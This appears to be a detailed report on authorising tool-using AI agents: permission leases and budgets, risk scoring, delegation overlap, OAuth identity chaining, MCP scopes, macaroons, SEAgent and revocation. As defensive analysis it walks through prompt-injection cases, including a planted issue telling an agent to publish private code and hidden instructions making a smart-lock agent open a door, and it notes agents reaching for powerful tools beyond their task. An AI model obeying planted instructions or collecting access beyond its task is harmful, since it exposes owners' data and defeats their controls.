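Most of the saving comes from returning the permissions early. An assistant that took both permissions at the start and returned them after the same 12 minutes would have used 144 units. Reading first therefore saves 51 units, and returning the permissions eight minutes early saves 96. A company could get much of the scheme's benefit just by having agents return permissions as soon as they finish.

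### An attack that the budget doesn't stop

In the second example, the assistant is summarising issues in the other public repository, and one issue contains a planted instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute.

| Minute | What the assistant does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Starts the summary | It has only its baseline |
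| 92–99 | Asks to read a private repository each minute | The issuer grants eight, and the cost climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute |
| 96 | Asks to open a pull request, a proposed change that the public can read | The ceiling refuses |
| 100 | Asks for a ninth private repository | The budget can't support it, so the owner gets a request, to which the issuer adds the next 21 |
| Just after 110 | Still holds the eight repositories | The budget runs out and the issuer withdraws all eight |
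| 125 | Asks again to open a pull request | The ceiling refuses, because the session has read private code |
| 130 | Waits for the owner | The request to the owner times out |

The ceiling stopped the disclosure. By minute 96 the assistant could read at least four private repositories and had most of its budget left, so without the ceiling it could have published them then. The budget limited the assistant to eight repositories, which it held for 11 to 18 minutes each, but a program can copy a repository much faster than that. The properties also have to outlast the access. At the second refusal, at minute 125, the assistant no longer had access to any private code, but it could still have published what it remembered.

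Parkinson and colleagues produced both examples with a short simulation, with parameters chosen to make the behaviour easy to see. They say the simulation isn't an empirical result. No real agent took part, so the examples explain the design but don't show that a planner would read before writing, or that the prices suit real work.

### What the guarantees depend on

Some of the scheme's protections don't depend on how the planner behaves. An agent can't hold a forbidden combination, and the scheme limits how much extra authority it can hold over time. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the limit for one hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 units. At the lowest possible price, that covers write access to five repositories for the whole hour. The limit would be the same with a flat price, because the multipliers only affect what an agent can buy with its budget.

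These guarantees hold only if every route by which the agent can act passes through the issuer, the baseline stays within the ceiling, the properties are labelled correctly, and credentials expire or are cancelled promptly.

Parkinson and colleagues call the condition about routes the most demanding, and the retailer falls far short of it. The mail vendor's tool server keeps its own key to the mailbox, and the reporting account's password is in a configuration file. An issuer that controlled neither credential would calculate a low price for an agent that could read the whole customer database and email anyone. The support agent also saves notes from one complaint to the next, so its context survives the session. A new session would start with customers' details but without the "sensitive data" label.

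Labelling tools is difficult even for careful people. For their experiment on tool choice, Parkinson and colleagues had a language model label tools as read, write or administer, and asked an independent person to label 150 of them. The two agreed on 82%. In 20 of the 27 disagreements, the model's label was "write" and the person's was "administer". With the suggested weights, the model's label would make such a tool count only a third as much toward the agent's limit.

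That experiment also comes closest to testing the scheme's central idea, that a planner will choose less authority if it can see the price. Labels with a fixed rating reduced early use of powerful tools, but with several models they mostly delayed that use rather than preventing it. A price that rises with what the agent already holds, charged against a budget that can run out, might work better or worse, but nobody has yet tested one on agents.

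### Scoring the risk of each request

Kurtz and Krawiecka propose judging each request by its circumstances. Their composite risk score combines four things:

- how sensitive the data is
- how hard the action would be to undo
- how far the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour
- how well it fits the task

The organisation chooses the weights. A request with a high score goes first to a separate language model rather than a person, because people are slow and an attacker could exhaust them with a flood of requests. The model compares the request with the agent's written task. If a risky request fits the task, the system might allow it and keep a more detailed log. If it doesn't fit, the system refuses it or asks a person.

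This could catch things that fixed rules miss, such as the financial projections sent to an outsider at an unusual hour. It would have more trouble with the stolen home address, because the support agent's task is to look up customers and answer them. The agent sends about a hundred replies a day, so one more would look normal. The system would have to detect that the record belonged to someone other than the recipient, which a simple rule can check more reliably.

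Kurtz and Krawiecka want the second model isolated from the agent's own reasoning, so that a planted instruction can't fool both. But the second model also has to look at what the agent is currently doing, which may include the planted text. They acknowledge that keeping the two separate is an open engineering problem.

Nobody has tested the scoring system. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe it as a research and development agenda and say its categories, weights and thresholds need trials in real deployments. Until then, a company would be safer using the score to decide which requests to log and examine than to decide which to allow.

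### When the rules block useful work

Every control described here will sometimes stop an agent from doing its job. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge such controls by false refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent. Few evaluations cover all of these.

Forbidding combinations is the bluntest control because it blocks the many useful jobs that need all three of Meta's properties. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a programmer who wants to move private code into a public repository. The ceiling blocks this if the session has also read untrusted text, even though publishing the code is the purpose of the task. Starting a new session doesn't help if it has to read the same material. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that the owner could approve a single exception, or a trusted process could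 clean the untrusted material and pass the result to a separate session.

If the support agent relied on exceptions, an employee would spend over 50 minutes a day approving its roughly 103 replies, at 30 seconds each. Passing on a cleaned result suits the retailer better. One session could read the customer's message and extract only an order number and one of ten types of complaint. Another, which never sees the message, could look up the order, decide on the refund, and write to the address on file. A planted instruction won't fit into an order number. If the fraudster gives another customer's order number, the reply goes to that customer. Complaints that don't fit any of the ten types would have to go to an employee.

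A budget can also block legitimate work. If it is too small, the agent keeps stopping. An attacker can also use it up on purpose, forcing the next honest customer to wait. Parkinson and colleagues reply that a request the budget can't cover goes to the owner instead of failing, and that a drained budget is a useful warning. If an agent keeps needing the same permission, the system can propose adding it to the baseline. The owner should treat such proposals with care, because the support agent got too much access through a series of reasonable additions.

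### Prompts that people approve by habit

Most of these designs eventually ask a person for approval. The 93% approval rate for permission prompts mentioned earlier comes from *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic's report on users of its own coding agent. Parkinson and colleagues cite the figure in arguing that people tend to approve broad access to get on with their work.

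As with access reviews, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them malicious. Careful users might refuse those five and 65 others that the task didn't need. Careless users might refuse 70 at random and approve four or five of the malicious ones. Both groups would have approved 93%. A company could tell them apart by planting bad requests, as it can with access reviewers. Parkinson and colleagues propose a similar study.

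One remedy is to ask for approval less often. On AgentDojo, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. The two figures aren't comparable, because one counts changes to the rules and the other counts requests from the user. MiniScope's simulated user had to confirm only a quarter as often as under a system that asked about each operation separately. MiniScope asks less often because each approval covers a group of operations, which means each approval also allows more.

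Another remedy is to make each request easier to judge. In the attack on the private repositories, the owner would see one request for 22 repositories during a task meant to summarise issues, which is much more suspicious than 22 separate requests for one repository each. Parkinson and colleagues also want the issuer to write the explanation from its own facts, because an agent under an attacker's control would give a reassuring reason.

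Progent's results suggest that habitual approval need not be disastrous if the initial rules are tight. Its 1.0% came from tests in which the approver accepted everything, and attacks that tried to trick the model into loosening the rules raised the figure only slightly. For the retailer, this would be a reason to spend the operations director's time on the support agent's starting rules and forbidden combinations, and to leave as few decisions as possible to an employee with a queue of complaints.

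## Passing authority between agents and organisations, and taking it back

Even if the retailer keeps the support agent's permissions narrow, it can lose control of them when the agent acts for somebody else or passes work on. An employee may use the agent to do things she isn't permitted to do herself, and another company may keep accepting a token after the retailer has decided to revoke it.

### The overlap between user and agent

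An agent acting for a user should be able to do only what both of them may do. If *U* is the set of things the user may do and *A* is the set of things the agent may do, the agent should work with *U* ∩ *A*, the permissions that appear in both. Suppose a junior employee asks the support agent for help with a complaint:

- *U* = {read customer record, read invoices, change delivery address}
- *A* = {read customer record, read invoices, pay refunds}
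- *U* ∩ *A* = {read customer record, read invoices}

If the agent used its own full rights, she could get it to pay a refund she isn't allowed to issue herself, which is the confused deputy problem again. Under the overlap rule, the agent can't pay that refund for her. It also can't change the delivery address, because nobody gave it that permission.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the failure similarly. If *R* is the set of permitted (subject, resource) pairs, the failure occurs when an agent uses a resource for a user and (agent, resource) is in *R* but (user, resource) is not.

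The rule extends to longer chains. If the support agent passes the work to a second agent with permissions *B*, the second agent should work with *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *B*. Each further delegation can shrink this set but can't enlarge it.

The rule barely limits the agent when the user has broad access. The head of support has almost all the permissions her agent has, so the overlap is nearly all of *A*, including any dangerous combinations. Tallam therefore treats the authority of the person who starts a task as necessary but not sufficient for access further down the chain, so the task also needs its own limit.

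It also assumes that the user has permissions. A customer who e-mails a complaint has no account in the billing system, so the overlap would be empty and the agent couldn't help her. For customers, the agent has to act in its own name under a separate rule, such as one that limits it to the sender's own record.

Conversations with several people are harder still. South notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions. Suppose the finance manager and the junior employee are in the same chat channel, and the manager asks the agent about a supplier's debts. If the agent uses the manager's permissions to answer, the junior employee can read the answer too. The agent can safely use only the permissions shared by everyone who can see the reply, so adding a colleague to the channel may make it less useful to all of them.

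### One request across two companies

Suppose the junior employee asks the support agent where a customer's parcel is. The support agent hands the question to a parcel agent, which queries the courier company's tracking system. The retailer and the courier each have their own authorisation server, so neither can simply accept the other's access tokens.

Within the retailer, the agents can use token exchange, in which a program exchanges one token for another at an authorisation server. The new token may be for a different recipient or have a narrower scope. To get access to the courier's systems, the agents can use identity chaining. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026) builds this from token exchange and an older standard for signed grants. The retailer's server issues a short-lived grant, and the courier's server accepts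 that grant and issues its own token in return.

| Step | Credential | What it contains | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to support agent | Access token from the retailer's server | The employee as the user, the support agent as the one acting; permission to read orders and track parcels | The retailer's systems |
| Support agent to parcel agent | Exchanged token from the retailer's server | The employee as the user, the parcel agent as the one acting, the support agent as an earlier actor; permission to track parcels | The retailer's systems |
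| Parcel agent to the courier's server | Signed grant from the retailer's server | The employee, under a name the courier recognises; permission to track parcels; the courier's server as the only recipient | The courier's server, with the retailer's public key |
| Parcel agent to the tracking system | Access token from the courier's server | Whatever the courier's server copied from the grant | The courier's systems |

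A well-built chain would look like this, but OAuth doesn't require the retailer to build it this way, and the employee's identity can disappear at several points.

Proof of who made a request is probably lost most often at a tool server with its own key. If the parcel agent used a tool server that held one courier API key for the whole company, the courier would see only that key. Proof can also be lost when agents exchange plain messages. If the support agent writes "please track this parcel" to the courier's agent, the message doesn't prove who originally asked.

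The user's identity can also be removed deliberately when a request passes from one company to another. Schwenkschuster and colleagues let both servers add, change or remove information about the user. One reason is that people have different identifiers in different places, and another is privacy, since a courier doesn't need to know an employee's job title. The courier's server has to refuse a grant if it can't identify the subject, but the retailer could satisfy that rule with a company-wide identifier such as "retailer support desk". The courier would then have a valid token but couldn't tell from it which employee had made the request.

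Under the token exchange standard, recipients are supposed to base their decisions on the user and the current actor, even when the chain is complete. Earlier actors are included for information only, so the support agent's name in the second token helps an investigator afterwards but shouldn't affect whether the request succeeds.

The meaning of a permission can also change as it passes between organisations. The identity chaining draft requires servers to check that nobody asks for more than the original token allowed, but it doesn't define a common format for permissions. At the retailer, "track parcels" may mean seeing a delivery date. If the courier's version also shows the recipient's signature and phone number, the agent gains authority even though every check succeeded.

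### Avoiding thousands of consent screens

Identity chaining needs an agreement between the two companies. A related method, informally called Cross App Access, reuses an agreement that often exists already, because many companies let staff log in to outside services with their work account. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how an application can exchange proof of an employee's login for a grant from the company's identity provider, then present the grant to a service that already trusts that provider.

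Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to the Model Context Protocol that became stable in June 2026, lets a company decide which connections to allow. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, the extension makes the company's identity provider the authority on who may use which tool server. AI Beat (2026) gives the example of 500 engineers with 12 connectors each, who would otherwise face 6,000 separate consent screens, and the IT department could neither see nor cancel those approvals in bulk.

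This would improve access reviews, since connections that used to sit in hundreds of personal accounts would appear in one place. But it covers only services that trust the company's identity provider. It wouldn't replace the API key at the retailer's mail vendor, and it can't show whether two permitted connections are dangerous together.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the protocol's main authorisation rules, which are optional. It is part of the revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026) described as still current in September. A tool server that runs on the user's own computer should take its credentials from its environment instead of following these rules. In practice, the credential is often a long-lived key in a settings file.

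Where the rules apply, each token is issued for one tool server, and other servers must reject it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server to pass on the token it received. To call another service, the server needs a separate token from that service's authorisation server. A dishonest tool server therefore can't take the agent's token and use it elsewhere. But neither document requires the second token to name the original user, so the ban on passing on tokens can also prevent the second service from learning who that user is.

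The protocol's procedure for getting more access has a step for adding scopes but none for dropping them. If an agent that may only read files tries to write one, the server refuses and names the missing scope. The agent's software then requests a new token that covers the scopes it requested before plus the new one, so that it doesn't lose permissions it may need for other work. If the agent later needs to delete a file, its software requests all three scopes.

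This spares the user from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but an agent that follows the specification correctly will accumulate permissions on each server until somebody intervenes. Parkinson and colleagues' leases would counter this accumulation. Without leases, a company could start each task with a fresh, minimal request and discard the larger token when the task ends.

### Credentials that can only shrink

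Token exchange relies on a server to narrow each credential. Macaroons, which researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a credential without asking anyone. They use a keyed hash, which computes a short code from a secret and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly work out the secret from the code.

1. The billing system has a secret key *k*. It gives the support agent the text "pay refunds" and the code *s*₀ = H(*k*, "pay refunds").
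2. The support agent adds "up to $50", calculates *s*₁ = H(*s*₀, "up to $50"), and passes both texts and *s*₁ to a second agent. It keeps *s*₀ to itself.
3. The second agent can add "order 5531 only" in the same way. It can't remove the $50 limit, because it would need *s*₀ to calculate a valid code without it.
4. The billing system starts from *k*, repeats the calculation, and pays only if the code matches and the refund meets every condition.

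The billing system has to hold the secret to check the code, so this design doesn't suit a courier that wants to verify the retailer's credentials. Later designs use public-key signatures, which anyone can verify. Tallam describes a 2026 proposal by Prakash that applies one such design, Biscuit, to chains of agents. In Prakash's tests, verification took 0.049 milliseconds and the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Those are Prakash's own figures, but they suggest that the approach isn't too slow to use.

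Narrowing a credential before passing it on limits only the recipient. The support agent still has the broader version, and an agent that collects narrow credentials from ten colleagues has the combined access of all ten credentials.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., January 2025) focuses on proving who authorised an agent. It proposes extending OAuth and its companion standard for logins with one token that identifies the agent and another that records what the user delegated to it. It would also translate permissions written in ordinary language into rules that software can enforce and an auditor can inspect. This research design would give reviewers the evidence that is missing when a log shows only the user's name, but services would have to adopt it before a company could rely on it.

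A buyer comparing products should ask which of these the vendor supports, because their status differs a good deal.

| Mechanism | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Published internet standard since January 2020 |
| Identity chaining | Approved as a proposed standard and awaiting publication; some products, including Keycloak 26.5, already implement it |
| Identity assertion grant (Cross App Access) | Working-group draft |
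| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Published specification, optional |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Stable extension to that protocol, optional |
| Macaroons | Published research design |
| Prakash's tokens, authenticated delegation | Research proposals |

### Correct checks, wrong result

All these mechanisms help a system decide whether to allow one request. Tallam's May 2026 paper argues that a chain of agents can go wrong even when every one of those decisions is right, and calls the problem authorisation propagation.

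In its main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. A coordinating agent splits the task into three searches, covering the accounts, the legal annexes and a review committee's memo. The searching agent is allowed to read the first two but not the memo, which describes a possible large liability. The system correctly refuses access to the memo, so no data leaks. Another agent then writes a summary from the remaining material. If nobody tells the analyst that a source is missing, she may mistake this summary for a complete one.

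Requests that are each permitted can also break a rule when combined, as the support agent's can. Tallam cites an attack that splits a legitimate-looking task into harmless parts. It succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios, but that is a small set, chosen by the attack's developers.

Tallam lists seven things a system would need:

- an identity and limited permissions for each agent
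- a record and a limit for each delegation
- a check each time an agent retrieves data
- rules about which sources an agent may combine for a given person
- one record that covers the whole task
- a deliberate choice of when to check that authority is still valid
- a way to find every result that came from improper access

According to Tallam, no existing framework provides all seven. Companies are most likely to overlook the last. If the parcel agent read the wrong customer's address at ten o'clock, cancelling its token at eleven doesn't correct the three letters other agents have since sent there.

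The paper also describes three faults in one working business platform, none of which involved an attacker. In the first, a user's session was supposed to be limited to a single workspace, but when the system failed to set that limit, it carried on with the user's general access. In the second, the system reported that a workspace session had started properly when the limit hadn't taken effect. In the third, the platform checked which extension was calling but couldn't prove that the extension's software was genuine. Engineers fixed the first two by making the request fail if the limit didn't take effect.

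Tallam acknowledges that three cases from one system don't prove the theory, but they do suggest a useful test. The retailer could break the token exchange on purpose and see what the parcel agent does. If the agent falls back on a company-wide courier key to answer the customer, its access is no longer narrowed at all when something has gone wrong.

### Rules that follow information between agents

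*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAgent, a system that tries to enforce rules over a whole chain. It uses mandatory access control, in which an organisation sets rules that the agents can't change. For each request, SEAgent builds a graph of which agents, tools and databases have passed information to one another. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against the rules, then blocks the call, allows it or asks the user.

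In the SEAgent paper's example, a user installs a web browsing agent with hidden instructions to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. The browsing agent can't use the lock itself, but the lock agent acts on its message. A check on the lock agent alone would find nothing wrong, since it is allowed to open doors. SEAgent detects the path from an unverified agent through the lock agent to a sensitive tool, and blocks it.

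On the AgentDojo benchmark, planted instructions succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against SEAgent. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the success rate without protection ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the kind of attack, and SEAgent again stopped every attack.

But these tests covered attacks on single agents. The researchers had no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so their evidence for such attacks is the smart-lock case. They ran SEAgent on a benchmark with several cooperating agents, but switched off the labels and rules because the tools were simulated. That run measured speed and task completion, so it can't show whether the rules would interfere with real cooperation.

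SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks on API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary tasks. But in a version that tested its memory component, accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74.4% to 50.0%, though it rose on shorter and longer tasks.

The retailer would have more trouble than those figures suggest. One of SEAgent's standard rules blocks any sensitive change that follows from unfiltered outside material. The support agent reads a stranger's e-mail before every refund, so the rule would probably block every refund. If the retailer let users choose "always allow this pattern", each choice would add a permanent exception that somebody would have to review like any other grant.

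SEAgent also allows any call that no rule forbids, the reverse of Progent's approach. Its designers assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to. Yang and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because its agents turned to powerful tools after a simple error.

### What continues after a withdrawal

Suppose the retailer withdraws the parcel agent's access at noon. The retailer's authorisation server can immediately stop issuing new tokens, but several things may continue.

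Many services verify a token by checking its signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it, so they will accept the token until it expires.

Some services ask the issuing server whether a token is still valid, but may save the answer for a few minutes to reduce traffic, so they may accept a revoked token during that time. A tool server may also have saved its own tokens for the services behind it, and these may still work after the agent's token is revoked.

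If the courier's server issues an hour-long token at 11:59, the token works until 12:59, whatever happens at the retailer. Schwenkschuster and colleagues advise against issuing refresh tokens in this situation, because the agent could keep renewing its access at the courier after the retailer had withdrawn it. The advice isn't binding, so the retailer should ask whether the courier follows it.

Cancelling an agent's token may not stop requests already under way. A refund that the billing system accepted at 11:58 may reach the bank at 12:05, even if the token is cancelled in between. A service can check the token again just before it makes a change final, but cancelling the token won't reverse a payment the bank has already received.

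For payments, it may be better not to give an agent lasting permission that someone must later revoke. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) describes an early draft in which the service rejects a risky request, such as a $5,000 transfer, and returns a signed description of it. A person approves that description, and the agent gets a token for that one operation. The agent can't show the approver a different amount, because changing the description would break the signature. The draft has no formal standing yet, and if services used it for every request, people would again approve out of habit.

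### Signals between systems

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard way for one system to notify another of changes such as the end of a session or a new credential. The receiving system can then cut off access without waiting for a token to expire. The OpenID Foundation published the final specification, with eight types of event, in summer 2025. DeCock notes that it leaves many choices to implementers, so two products that support CAEP may not work together. A stricter profile is meant to fix this, and the foundation's members were due to vote on it between 26 September and 10 October 2026.

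How much a signal helps depends on the delay. Suppose a token is valid for one hour, the retailer withdraws access at a random moment in that hour, and the agent makes two calls a second.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Average calls after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 3,600 |
| Signal that takes effect after 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 30 seconds | About 60 |
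| Receiver checks for signals every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | About 2.4 minutes | About 290 |

The 30 seconds is an assumption, and a company should measure its own delay. Reliability matters as much as speed. If one signal in 20 never arrives, the average exposure in the second row rises to almost two minutes:

0.95 × 30 seconds + 0.05 × 30 minutes ≈ 119 seconds

About three-quarters of that comes from the few lost signals. A company that already has fast signals would gain more from detecting failed deliveries than from speeding up the successful ones.

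Shorter token lifetimes are a simpler alternative. A five-minute token limits exposure to five minutes even if the receiving system doesn't support CAEP, but it requires 12 times as many token requests as a one-hour token. Another option, which Tallam takes from Parakhin's work, is to limit the number of operations between checks. If an agent has to confirm its authority after every 50 calls, it can make at most 50 after that authority is withdrawn, however fast it works. Parakhin calculates a 120-fold reduction in unauthorised operations, but that figure depends on the agent's speed and the token lifetime used for comparison.

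### Why nobody can revoke everything

The retailer's server controls the support agent's billing tokens, the mail vendor controls its mailbox key, and the courier's server controls the tokens it has issued. None of them can cancel a credential that another one issued, and none has a complete list of the agent's credentials. If all the agent's connections depended on one identity provider, an administrator could end its access by disabling it there and waiting for the last token to expire, but here that would leave some connections working.

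CAEP doesn't remove this difficulty, because the sender and receiver have to agree in advance to exchange signals and have to mean the same person or agent. Protecting employees' privacy can also make revocation harder. If the retailer replaced its employee's name with "retailer support desk" before sending the grant, the courier can't end her access without cutting off the whole support desk. A private reference number for each employee would solve this, as long as both companies kept it and the courier attached it to every token it issued.

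A signal to end access also goes no further than the first company that fails to pass it on. The courier may use a local delivery firm with its own server and tokens. The retailer has no contract with that firm and may not know it exists. Even if the courier cooperates fully with the retailer, access at the delivery firm ends only if the courier sends its own signal and the firm acts on it.

Fixed API keys are the worst case because they may have no expiry date and no authorisation server that can revoke them. Somebody has to replace each key by hand, as Drift customers needed to do with the tokens pasted into their support cases.

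The retailer can at least find out in advance how long a full withdrawal would take. For each of the agent's outside connections, it should record who can cancel the access, how to reach them at night, and how long existing tokens last. It should also rehearse the withdrawal, because a vendor's promise to act "immediately" may depend on one person reading a support queue. In an emergency, the quickest step is usually to stop the agent's program and block its network connection, which takes seconds. But anyone who has copied the agent's credentials can still use them until every issuer has cancelled them.
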